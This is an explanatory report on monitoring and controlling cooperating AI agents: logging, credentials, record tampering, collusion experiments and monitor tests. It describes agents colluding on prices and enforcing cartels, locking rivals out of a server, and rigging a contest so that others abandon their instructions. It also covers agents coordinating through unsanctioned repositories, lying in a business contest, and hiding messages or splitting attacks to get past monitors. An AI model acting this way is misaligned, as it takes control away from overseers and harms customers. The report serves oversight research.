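A message log shows what agents told each other. Each entry needs the sender's run ID, the recipients, the time, the text and, for a reply, the message it answers. It should also record when a recipient opened the message, since an unopened message can't have changed anything. Without this log, an organisation may know that two agents were in contact but not what they discussed. OpenTelemetry's conventions make recording message content and the agent's instructions opt-in, so an organisation that keeps the defaults won't have this information.

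Agents also merge and rewrite one another's text, and the author's name can be lost. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a fallback in which the system uses a secret key to leave a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words. An auditor who holds the registry of keys can then work out from the finished text which agent wrote which passage. This works only if engineers set it up beforehand, and heavy rewriting gradually destroys the pattern.

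A message log covers only the channels built for messages. In their paper on IDs for AI systems, Chan and colleagues treat two instances as causally independent unless they interact or affect a shared entity, such as one user's bank account. Inside a company, the shared entities include files, caches, databases and code repositories. Agents can cooperate by leaving files for one another, and an organisation will wrongly treat those agents as independent if it doesn't log who reads and writes each file.

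It is usually easier to find out what an agent wrote than what it read. A code repository's history records who made each change but not who viewed it. OpenTelemetry's conventions class reading a file through a tool as an ordinary tool call, and they list no operation specifically for reading what another agent wrote. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that existing systems often record sources or tool calls but do little to trace information from one agent to the next.

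An agent's request can pass information to other agents. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* that the OpenAI agents of July 2026 noticed paths that other agents had fetched from a shared package cache. An agent can also learn from file names just by listing a folder. The log therefore needs to include listings and failed requests as well as successful reads. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separating agents' stored data where possible, giving each agent its own namespace and logging access.

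The log also has to preserve successive versions. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) describes two agents that each set the title of a task and add a label to it. If the file keeps only the last write, one agent's record is silently lost. A format that stores each change as a separate event keeps both labels. An investigator with only the surviving file would see no sign that the other agent had worked on the task.

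### Credentials and protected copies

A server usually recognises a program by its credential, such as a key, password or certificate. If ten runs use the same key, the server's log shows one user, and nobody can tell from it which run wrote a file. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that OAuth tokens, which let a program act on someone's account, can't link the activities of sub-agents to the agent that created them.

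Investigators cannot rely on behaviour to tell agents apart. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that one agent may act differently each time it receives the same prompt. Different agents can also act alike, as when 18 agents independently chose the branch name "mvp-game-loop". Standards bodies have mostly responded by treating agents as workloads, which are running programs that receive their own certificates from the infrastructure. Some proposals also tie the certificate to a human or organisational owner. Separate credentials can still be stolen, so an ID in a log is only one piece of evidence. Chan and colleagues warn that overreliance on IDs could lead to false accusations.

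The remaining worry is that the records may be false. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the scaffolding writes the record of a run. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the scaffolding.

A common protection is the hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint computed from the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding agent called aider. They then made the scaffolding leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. All 28 records passed verification, because the chain can reveal changes made after the scaffolding writes a record but not whether the record was accurate when written.

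Records can also end up incomplete without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, the scaffolding rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, rejections for this reason or for an invalid argument left gaps in the records of 19 runs, and those records still looked complete.

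To detect altered records, Dai and colleagues kept a second log outside the scaffolding, covering what passes between the scaffolding and the model and which processes the scaffolding starts. They compared this log with the scaffolding's own record and detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. On another set, the best AI reader, given only the scaffolding's record, noticed about half of the alterations.

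Researchers altered these records, which came from single agents, so the result is weak evidence about agents that try to evade the ledger. But the same principle applies to shared objects. A cache server can keep its own log of requests, which an investigator can compare with the agents' transcripts. Both the log and the transcripts should go to a separate system where agents can't delete or change entries. Someone should also get an alert when entries stop arriving, since one setting at Anthropic turned off a classifier and its logs for almost a year.

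### Five agents and a package cache

In an invented example, agent A leads a security test of a company's website. It delegates writing test programs to B and searching for open ports to C. Agent D leads a separate test of the payment system and delegates part of it to E. Of the ten possible pairs of agents, the records show delegation in three (A to B, A to C and D to E). The message log shows traffic only within those three pairs, so the two teams appear to be working independently.

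All five agents also use a package cache, a server that stores software so that agents do not have to download it from the internet each time. In this example, they can upload to it as well. The message log does not cover the cache, but the cache's own log contains four relevant entries.

| Time | Agent | Action | Object | Writer of that version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | B | write | csv-tools, version 1 | B |
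| 10:15 | E | read | csv-tools, version 1 | B |
| 10:40 | E | write | port-notes, version 1 | E |
| 10:52 | C | read | port-notes, version 1 | E |

Each read adds a link from the agent that wrote the version received to the agent that read it, unless they are the same agent. Setting aside the pairs that already have a delegation link leaves two undeclared links here, from B to E and from E to C. Both connect agents on different teams.

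This result depends on each layer of records. If the agents had shared a credential, all four entries would have the same name and the rule would add no links. If the log had omitted version numbers and A had replaced csv-tools at 10:20, an analyst matching the current file to its writer would have wrongly linked A to E. If C could edit the log, the last line might be missing.

The times matter as well. E read B's package before writing port-notes, so information B had could have reached C through E. If E had written port-notes at 10:10, these entries would show no such route.

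### When a shared read amounts to cooperation

The link from B to E may well be the result of ordinary work. E needed a program to read spreadsheets, found one in the cache and installed it. E would have done the same if a person had uploaded the package.

Abrahamsson and colleagues recorded both harmless and useful reads in a single run of four agents. The agents shared a store that their instructions described as private. Agents 1 and 3 each had to report the eighth term of a different sequence. Both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term", and agent 3's 77 replaced agent 1's 52. When agent 1 read the entry, it noted the stored value was incorrect and submitted 52. The rule would link agents 1 and 3, although neither had helped the other.

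In the same run, agents 0 and 2 each had the numbers for half of a calculation. Each read the half that the other had saved, and both submitted 1326, which neither could have worked out alone. In the access log, their reads look just like the accidental one. (Even here, Abrahamsson and colleagues do not claim that either agent saved its half for the other's benefit, because none of their counts measures intention.)

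To decide whether agents E and C cooperated, a reviewer has to check whether C used E's notes as well as whether it read them. Suppose C plans to test 400 ports, then reads port-notes, where E covers the first 200, and tests only the last 200. That change of plan is good evidence that C used the notes, though C might have cut its plan for another reason, such as a shortage of time. Running C again with a different file in the cache would help to show why it changed its plan.

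C's chain of thought may also mention that "another agent" has done half the ports. That would show that C knew the notes came from someone else, which can't be established from the log alone. But such a mention doesn't prove cooperation, because agents also mention rivals, as they did in the fight over the server. An agent can also use another's work without mentioning it.

A reply is stronger evidence of cooperation than one agent using another's notes. If C uses E's notes and then uploads its own results as port-notes-2, and E reads them and skips those ports, each agent has adjusted its work to the other's. Until then, C may only have found notes that E kept for itself, in which case the two agents weren't helping each other. The content must also make sense as a reply, because two unrelated programs that update the same status file will also take turns writing and reading.

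*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule to a much larger, real run. An agent running Claude Opus 4.7 had to produce a machine-learning paper, and it launched helpers 79 times. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, matched each recorded file access to an earlier write by another session. They obtained 922 access records across 131 sessions, and 346 of those records connected one helper to another. Two-thirds of the records involved the manuscript's folder.

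Pilditch and colleagues had less success determining what each access was for. Fixed rules supplied a purpose for 150 records and an AI judge for another 214, which left 558, or about 60%, unclear. The judge gave the same answer in all five attempts for 77.6% of the records it labelled, though consistent labels can still be wrong. In one case they could describe well, a helper opened a review of the paper after being told to fix nine problems with the paper's presentation. Pilditch and colleagues caution that a record of access doesn't show that an agent used what it opened, and even in this case someone would have to inspect the later edits to know what the helper did with the review.

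Two agents may also have worked together even if the graph shows no link between them. The software missed some shell commands and direct messages, and the scaffolding had not saved what agents received when they read a file.

### What the records cost

The text itself is cheap to store. The run that Pilditch and colleagues studied generated 13 million tokens, or about 50 megabytes at four characters per token. Costs rise when an organisation saves the same text repeatedly. At every step, the scaffolding sends the model everything in the run so far. If each of 500 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the final transcript is 500,000 tokens long. Saving the full input at each step would store 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 500) tokens, or about 125 million, which is 250 times as much. Saving only what each step adds avoids this. Old versions of large files and datasets are harder to store cheaply. A fingerprint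 of each version is tiny and can prove that two agents handled the same file, but nobody can recover the file's content from it.

Searching the logs may be a bigger problem than storing them. OpenTelemetry's earlier design recorded a separate event for every message. The database company Greptime (2026) reports that long conversations produced too many of these events, and that they were "painful to query and correlate".

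Deleting logs early reduces both problems, but it can also remove the records needed to show which agents worked together. Chan and colleagues mention that Google's service for customers who want no logging still kept logs for 72 hours, at least in 2024. The OpenAI agents used their message board from 7 to 13 July 2026. If their logs had been deleted after 72 hours, the record of how they started using the board would have been gone before they stopped.

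Logs of agents also record the staff who use them. An employee's agent may read their email, drafts and personnel files, and its transcript can reveal how fast the employee works or what they ask for help with. Chan and colleagues observe that logs may count as personal data under European law. They suggest limiting how much detail each reader of the logs can see and how many records they can open. A workable compromise for monitoring cooperation would be to let a routine monitor see the links between agents under coded names, and to require a stated reason before anyone opens the text behind them. However, the links alone are often ambiguous, so reviewers may need to open the text in many cases.

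Keeping a complete log also conflicts with secrecy, because it gathers source code, unreleased research and perhaps passwords in one place, which makes it a valuable target. Deleting passwords before storage removes little that an investigator needs, but deleting whole messages may destroy the evidence. Agents should not be able to read the log, because they could learn from it what the monitors look for. They could also use it to pass messages to one another, since their own actions add entries.

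Links from ordinary work will probably take up the most staff time. If 100 agents all read and edit one shared file, the rule can produce up to 9,900 links, counting each direction separately. Ranking the links is safer than excluding routine traffic such as package downloads, because the OpenAI agents put their message board in a package cache and that exclusion would have hidden it. A package that a person published and hundreds of runs only install can go to the bottom of the list, while an object that agents from unrelated tasks both read and write is worth checking.

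An engineering team might want a log of this ordinary traffic even if it never suspected its agents of misconduct. In the experiments in *Before the Pull Request*, a log of coding agents working without coordination showed hundreds of conflicting edits and dozens of cases in which one agent redid work that another had finished. Locks that stopped two agents from taking the same task at once did not solve this repetition, because an agent could still pick up a task after another had completed it. Some of these failures leave no trace in the history of proposed code changes.

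## Experiments with agents that share a workspace

Access records can show that one agent opened another's file, but rarely how well the two then worked together. Experiments are better suited to that question because the researchers write every agent's instructions and can change one condition at a time. In its August 2026 study, Anthropic put groups of agents to work on tasks ranging from bug hunting to price setting. Researchers elsewhere have tested similar situations, and some of their results support Anthropic's, while others suggest that its findings hold only under particular conditions.

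### Searching for software flaws

Anthropic's 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. The agents with the forum missed 9 of those 21, even though they had about four times the budget.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the forum, because the group was also free to search outside the core code. Within the core code, the two methods did about equally well per token. The extra finds may therefore be due more to the wider search than to anything the agents told one another. Separating the two effects would have required a third set of agents with the same freedom but no forum.

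Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, also reads the result as a rough tie per token. He expects coordination to matter more in a real attack, because many agents can act before the defenders respond, and one agent may discover something that another needs.

When the agents ran on Opus 4.8 instead of Mythos Preview, the group found only 41 flaws. A test with one model is therefore a poor predictor of how another will use the same forum.

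Where the agents looked is more useful to an overseer than how many flaws they found. These agents had permission to leave the core code, but inside a company the same habit could take them into systems that nobody asked them to inspect. A count of flaws would not reveal this, but an overseer would see it by comparing the folders that agents open with the folders their task covers.

### Merged changes and shared code

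Building a program together is harder for agents than hunting for flaws, where a bug that one agent misses doesn't harm another's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours, using five Claude models, and tracked two measures of how they coordinated.

The first measure is the share of proposed code changes that the agents had merged into the common version by the end. The second is code sharing. For one agent and one file, this is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. To get a figure for the agent, Anthropic averages over files and gives more weight to those of which the agent wrote a larger part. If p is the proportion of a file that the agent wrote itself, then

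code sharing = Σ p · (1 − p) / Σ p

where both sums run over all the files. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another. Its code sharing is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18, while a plain average would be 0.5. Thanks to the weighting, an agent that works alone doesn't look like a collaborator just because it made a small correction to someone else's file.

The share of merged changes fell as the groups grew, most steeply for the two earliest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, agents on those models proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, and closed few of them. Their changes to the same files often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned those changes. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of what they proposed, but mainly because the typical agent kept to files it had written almost entirely itself. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high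 merge rate with a fair amount of shared code, though that amount was still low in absolute terms.

An overseer needs to know both the merge rate and how much code the agents share, because a high merge rate may mean only that they have divided up the files and hardly cooperate. A low merge rate among agents that work in the same files suggests that they are interfering with one another's work. Rising code sharing between agents on unrelated tasks would deserve a closer look, because nobody gave them a reason to edit the same files. Anthropic did not test either measure as an alarm, however, and neither measures the quality of the work, as every model produced bad games.

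A merged change is also weaker evidence of coordination than it seems. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents separate requests that affected the same code. In the complementary tasks, the agents had to agree on an interface, because otherwise one might write a function that returns a list while the other wrote code that expects a dictionary. In the contradictory tasks, the agents had to make conflicting changes to the same lines, although a joint solution existed.

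A single agent running Opus 4.8 and given both requests solved 86% of the complementary tasks and 62% of the contradictory ones. Two agents that worked at the same time, unaware of each other, solved 57% and 16%. In 53% of the failures on complementary tasks, the two changes merged cleanly but the combined program still failed because the halves used mismatched names or data formats. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) describes the same kind of failure and uses hidden tests to catch it after a clean merge. An organisation that wants to know whether its agents coordinated should test the combined program as well as count merges.

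Messages between the agents helped less than one might expect. Mediratta and colleagues measured a success rate of 32% on the contradictory tasks in the best of the ordinary messaging set-ups. The conversations would have reassured a reader, since 59% of those about contradictory tasks reached a concrete agreement on names or on who would edit what. But the agents left about a third of messages unread, and read only 21% to 23% of messages before making their first edit. Some pairs agreed on a sound design and then failed because each agent left the merging to the other.

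Having the agents take turns worked much better. When the second agent started from the first one's finished code, the pair solved 54% of the contradictory tasks. Agents that were shown the history of their partner's edits overwrote the partner's work in 30% of handovers, compared with 15% without the history. They often mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own task.

These results support Anthropic's view that agents struggle to work as peers. *CooperBench* (2026), a set of over 600 paired coding tasks, also supports this view. Agents working together had success rates 30% lower, on average, than agents doing both tasks alone.

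The merge rate can also exclude repeated work, because agents may abandon a duplicate before they propose it as a change. *Before the Pull Request* measured this repetition in a simulation of 32 agents. Without coordination, 78% of the completed work repeated what another agent had already finished. With locks on tasks in progress, the figure was 64%, and it dropped to zero once the agents could also see which tasks were done. The simulated agents were simple scripts, so the percentages don't predict what language models would do, but an organisation could calculate the same figure from its own task log.

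### Copies that choose alike

Agents made similar choices in other tests besides the one in which 18 of 30 gave their branches the same name. When Anthropic asked agents in separate runs to write short fiction on any subject, several called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another test, it asked a group of agents to work together and have each member create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which computes images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can translate its own source code. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

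Anthropic's examples include no comparison with people. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) provides one, using 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour, put to 301 people and 16 language models. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others had to match another participant's answer or differ from it. None of them could communicate with each other. Each model answered each question 50 times under each instruction, with no memory of earlier queries.

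Their measure is the agreement rate, the probability that two randomly chosen answers are the same. For N answers from one group, with m of them giving a particular response, it is

agreement rate = Σ m · (m − 1) / (N · (N − 1))

where the sum runs over the different responses. For the 30 branch names, this gives at least (18 × 17) / (30 × 29), or 35%, even if the other 12 agents all chose different names. The table shows the averages that Ballestero and colleagues found.

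| Instruction | Copies of one model | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 37% | 14% |
| Match the other's answer | 72% | 53% | 31% |
| Differ from the other's answer | 27% | 9% | 4% |

The first row shows that a match between two copies of one model is weak evidence of contact. Suppose that contact always leads to the same answer. A match then multiplies the odds of contact by 1/0.14, or about 7, for two people, but only by 1/0.58, or about 1.7, for two copies of one model. A reviewer who relies on intuitions about people will therefore suspect contact between copies far too readily.

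The second row shows that agents trying to give the same answer can often do so without communicating. When asked for any positive number, the models chose 1 in 5.8% of their answers, but when they had to match another model, they chose it in 78.8%. An organisation therefore can't rule out coordination by cutting every channel between its agents.

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a similar effect in a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating brings the highest score, but only if the others cooperate too. Without messages, models from one family cooperated 52.2% of the time, and a group of models from four different families never did. The paper suggests that similar training may give related models shared habits that help them coordinate.

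Conformity can also do harm when agents don't intend to coordinate. In Anthropic's queue experiment, all the agents tried to get in first, and almost no requests got through. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, the agents all settled on the same strategy. They betrayed one another at the same moment, even though they could communicate, and this lowered their rewards.

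An overseer can allow for conformity by first running copies of an agent separately, with the same instructions and no shared files, and recording how often they make the same choice. If agents on the shared system agree about as often, their agreement is no evidence of contact. Much higher agreement needs an explanation, which might be something harmless that they all read, such as a style guide. The baseline has to use the agents' real instructions, because one-word answers to questions about cities may reveal little about the choices agents make after hours of work. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more because they will have different backgrounds.

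### Collusion through public prices

When the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game had a private channel, their messages left easily understood evidence of coordination. In the first round, one seller wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. When the sellers matched prices through the public listings instead, they left no such messages.

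*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rates open discussion of this kind as the easiest form of collusion to detect by monitoring messages. It also warns against training agents to avoid triggering the monitor, which would push them towards less visible methods. One such method is collusion through public prices, which no message monitor will detect.

However, identical prices are not enough to prove collusion, because sellers with the same costs would also tend to reach the same price under ordinary competition. The test is whether the price is higher than competition would produce, and Anthropic does not give the price its sellers reached without a channel.

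In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran pricing games with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. The agents could not send messages. Two agents instructed to value long-run profit settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to market data. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three similar sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five.

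This partly contradicts Anthropic, which reports collusion in groups of three to eight agents but doesn't give separate results for each group size. The two games also used different models and rules, so it is unclear which result a company should expect. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices rose most with two or three similar agents. Mixing models doesn't reliably prevent this. When they paired a larger model with a smaller version, the larger one led, the smaller one followed, and prices stayed 21% above the competitive level.

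One might hope to catch this kind of collusion in the agents' written reasoning. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models over 300 rounds of a similar game without messages. They scored collusion as

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means ordinary competition and 1 means that the sellers earn as much as a single monopolist would. With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and GPT-5 scored 0.56. With three, the scores were 0.36 and 0.27, although they varied a lot between runs.

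Lee and Park conclude that reading the chain of thought can't serve as a safeguard on its own. GPT-5's reasoning accurately reported which rivals' prices influenced its own, so a check for dishonest reasoning would not have flagged it. But Sonnet 4.5 openly stated its intent to cooperate, and a reader looking for collusion could have found it. The paper compares reasoning with behaviour but does not measure how many cases an actual monitor misses. Its evidence supports checking prices as well as reasoning, but does not show that monitoring reasoning is useless.

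Tran and Yu (2026) show in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that price checks have their own weakness. A cartel lasts only if a member who undercuts the others ends up worse off. To test this, they copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to lower its price, and compare the rival's next move with its move in the original. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that enforces the cartel also drops to 1.63 or lower.

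One experiment tested two pairs of small models, acting as sellers, that had learned against different opponents. Both pairs charged about the same high price and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so nobody could have told them apart by their prices or profits. In the test, one seller in each pair cut its price by 10%. In one pair, the rival ignored the cut, so undercutting was profitable. In the other, the rival matched the cut in full, and the seller that undercut lost money.

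Among nine models that had no special training for the game, only GPT-5.2 answered price cuts this way, and it reached cartel-like prices in 2 of 8 sessions. Other models also wrote about price wars in up to 16% of their responses but never started one.

Keppo and colleagues would rightly reply that high prices harm customers whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Agents that overcharge because they misread the market need better instructions, while agents that enforce a cartel may need to be separated or replaced with a different mix of models. It makes sense for an overseer to look first for outcomes that are suspiciously good for the agents, and then use a copy of the system to find out why.

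Few companies run a market among their own agents, but many let agents compete for computing time or a shared budget. The length of a queue can then show agents what the others are doing, as posted prices do in a market. An overseer would also need to estimate how the agents would behave if each acted independently, which is simple to calculate in a pricing game but much harder for most office work.

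### Agreement that hides a missing fact

Agents can also coordinate too readily when they share information. Anthropic tested this with a "hidden profile" task, in which four agents discuss a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts that all of them know favour the wrong option. Each agent also has facts that the others lack, and combining these would show which option is right.

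In an invented example, four agents all know the same three points in favour of candidate A, and each knows a different single point in favour of B. Each agent alone prefers A because it knows three points for A and only one for B. Together, they know three points for A and four for B.

Over 400 episodes per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the evidence was not too difficult for the models. Anthropic compares the result with research on people, who tend to leave out facts that only they know, or to drop them once the others seem to agree.

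Four agents that agree may therefore be repeating the same partial evidence. An overseer can check by listing the facts in each agent's instructions and searching the discussion for them. If a decisive fact never appears, the agent that had it did not share it. If the fact appears and the vote still goes the wrong way, the other agents gave it too little weight.

Encouraging agents to trust one another more would not be a safe correction, because it would help a group with a hidden fact but hurt one with a liar in it. In another experiment, an agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody had warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could in principle notice the contradictions. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about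 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

The fight over a server came from an experiment that Anthropic modelled on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent won by force, for example by locking the others out; all but one gave up; all three agreed on a truce; or the conflict never ended.

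With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly ended within two hours.

In some episodes with the Mythos models, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and joining a truce. An overseer who looked only at the final state would record a peaceful result and miss the period when one agent controlled the server. A log of changes to accounts and permissions would show the lockout.

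A truce can also go against what people asked for. In several episodes, agents running Mythos 5 settled the dispute with a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent assigned to Rust considered which tests would favour Rust while looking neutral to the others. Rust won, and the other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their own instructions. Anyone could follow this arrangement from the records, but the agents had decided among themselves whose instructions to drop. In a company, that decision belongs to the people who gave the instructions, so an overseer should require a person to approve any change of task that agents negotiate.

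### From the laboratory to a company's own systems

In all these experiments, the researchers knew from the start which agents shared a workspace, so they could study how the agents cooperated without first having to detect the cooperation. On a company's own systems, with tens of thousands of agents, finding a cooperating group may be the hardest part, and none of these results show how often an overseer would find one.

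The experiments also can't show how common the problems are. Anthropic wrote instructions that were bound to clash, and Mediratta and colleagues selected tasks that required coordination. They say that their figures do not predict how often such conflicts arise in practice. The 98% rate for truces applies to agents that are already in conflict, so a company would still need to know how many of its agents come into conflict.

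Anthropic gave its groups forums, but agents elsewhere have found their own channels. Anderson cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute that copies of Mythos 5, during security testing, coordinated through public code repositories across separate test runs. Some used accounts that other agents had created. An experiment that supplies a forum provides little evidence of how often agents will look for a channel that nobody offered them.

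It is also unclear how the agents would have behaved if they had expected someone to stop them. Anthropic describes agents hiding their activity from rivals, but doesn't mention a monitor they had reason to avoid. Its results therefore don't show whether agents that hide things from one another would also hide them from people.

Results can also go out of date quickly, because training changes how agents treat one another. Anderson describes a simulated business contest in which Claude models lied and formed cartels. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out for Opus 4.8. A company that replaces its models every few months would have to repeat its tests each time, preferably on a copy of its own systems and with its agents' real instructions.

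## Tests of automated monitors on exchanges between agents

Researchers have mostly tested monitors of agents' exchanges on small groups of agents they had told to collude. Some monitors got nearly perfect scores, but often for reasons that would hardly apply to a company's own systems.

### From an exchange to an alert

Engineers who set up a monitor first choose the unit of review, which can be one message, one agent's transcript or a group of linked transcripts. They also decide what context to supply, such as the agents' instructions or a summary of the task. The monitor then scores each unit, and those above a threshold go to a person or to a second monitor that examines them more closely.

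In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested monitors on simulated committees of three to eight agents. Each committee discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options, only one of which the evidence supported. In 1,000 runs, the researchers secretly instructed some members to steer the vote towards the wrong option. The monitors scored each member's messages and combined the scores into one figure for the committee.

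The simplest way to combine them is to take the highest score. Another method, called a scan statistic, looks for the group of members whose scores stand out most from the rest. For a possible group C, it calculates

S(C) = (average score in C − average score outside C) / √(1/c + 1/d)

where c is the number of members in C and d the number outside it. Suppose five members score 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0. The two high scorers together get 3 / √(1/2 + 1/3), or about 3.3. Either of them alone gets about 2.0, and adding a third member to the pair gives about 2.2. The scan therefore names the pair, although nobody told it how many members to look for.

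Mohsin and Rahman set the threshold using committees without collusion. A false-alarm rate of 1% means that 19 of the 1,900 such committees in the main test score above it. The monitor's catch rate is the share of collusion attempts that score above the threshold.

A threshold that works for one kind of task may not work for another. When the researchers moved a monitor from committees to code reviews, its false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 2.5%. When they moved a monitor from code reviews to committees, the rate rose to 4%. Resetting the threshold takes only a sample of harmless traffic, but a company has to be fairly sure the traffic is harmless.

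### What each unit of review can reveal

Checking a single message takes little compute and may reveal a password or an open proposal to fix prices, but the message rarely shows what the exchange was for or what it led to.

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports tests on 50 simulated markets, ten under each of five conditions. In two of the conditions, one seller used the first letter of its message to tell another seller whether to hold or lower its price. A monitor that read only the first seller's messages reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets. A monitor that read every seller's messages couldn't distinguish the conditions either, and it flagged nine of the ten markets in which nobody colluded.

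A full transcript also shows an agent's actions and perhaps its reasoning, but it covers only that agent. Mohsin and Rahman cite an experiment in which attackers split an attack among several instances of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one instance at a time, unless the defender knew which instances belonged together. Researchers have also shown that agents can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so a monitor that reads every message may still miss some of what the agents communicate.

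Some harm is visible only when a monitor reads linked transcripts together. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed, and concludes that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system. But even when records link the transcripts, the monitor has much more text to read, and tests on failed tasks suggest that this is a serious difficulty.

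### Finding the agent and the step behind a failure

When a group of agents fails at a task, a reviewer may want to know which agent caused the failure and at which step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models can identify both, using Who&When, a dataset they collected of 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems.

Here, a decisive error is an action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This assumes that everything before the action stays the same and everything after it follows from the correction. If there are several such errors, the earliest counts. Three experts read the logs and marked the agent and step responsible for the failure in each.

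The researchers then had an AI judge search the logs for mistakes in three ways. The judge read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it thought contained the mistake. The table shows simple averages over two types of system, with and without the judge being given the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
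|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole log helped the judge name the right agent, probably because it could compare what all the agents had done. But it named the right step less often than a random guess would. In a combined method, the judge named an agent from the whole log and then checked only that agent's steps. On the logs of one hand-built system, this found the right step 12.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for the step-by-step method, but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log once.

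Accuracy fell as logs grew longer. In logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step, and an agent that works for hours can easily take more than 130 steps.

The judge was more useful for finding patterns across many logs. In the hand-built system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A company could use such a judge to find which role in a team needs attention, even if its verdicts on individual runs are unreliable.

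These results come from models that are now old, mainly GPT-4o. Who&When is also small and lacks variety, and its decisive errors tend to come early in the log, as *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) points out. A larger successor, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they know which step was responsible. However, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) still describes AI judges as expensive and sometimes unreliable on long runs.

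The rule of blaming the earliest error also suits debugging better than overseeing cooperation. Suppose one agent reports the wrong port and another uses it without checking. Correcting either mistake would have saved the task, but the rule assigns blame only to the first agent. If agents collude, several may be responsible, and their assigned task may even succeed.

### How often human reviewers agree

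People find this work hard too. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent about 84 hours on it, or nearly half an hour per log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

Researchers often measure agreement between reviewers with kappa, which allows for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

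In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently labelled 536 failures of multi-agent systems. Pairs of labellers chose exactly the same categories 64.7% of the time. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.574. This implies that pairs would have agreed about 17% of the time by chance. The labellers agreed more on where things went wrong, with all three picking the same point in 73.9% of cases.

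*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.398 among four experts on one aspect of coordination, roughly whether the agents had confirmed the facts they exchanged. By contrast, *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) gives a figure of 0.88 for MAST, a widely cited list of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail, which its creators built from 150 traces. The figures show that agreement depends heavily on what people are asked to judge, but not which reviewers were more careful, because the teams used different categories and data.

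The 0.88 also doesn't apply to the whole MAST collection. *The Ineliminable Anchor* reports that a language model labelled the collection's 1,642 traces. Such labels may be good enough to count broad types of failure, but *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that models given whole debates struggled to connect failures to specific turns.

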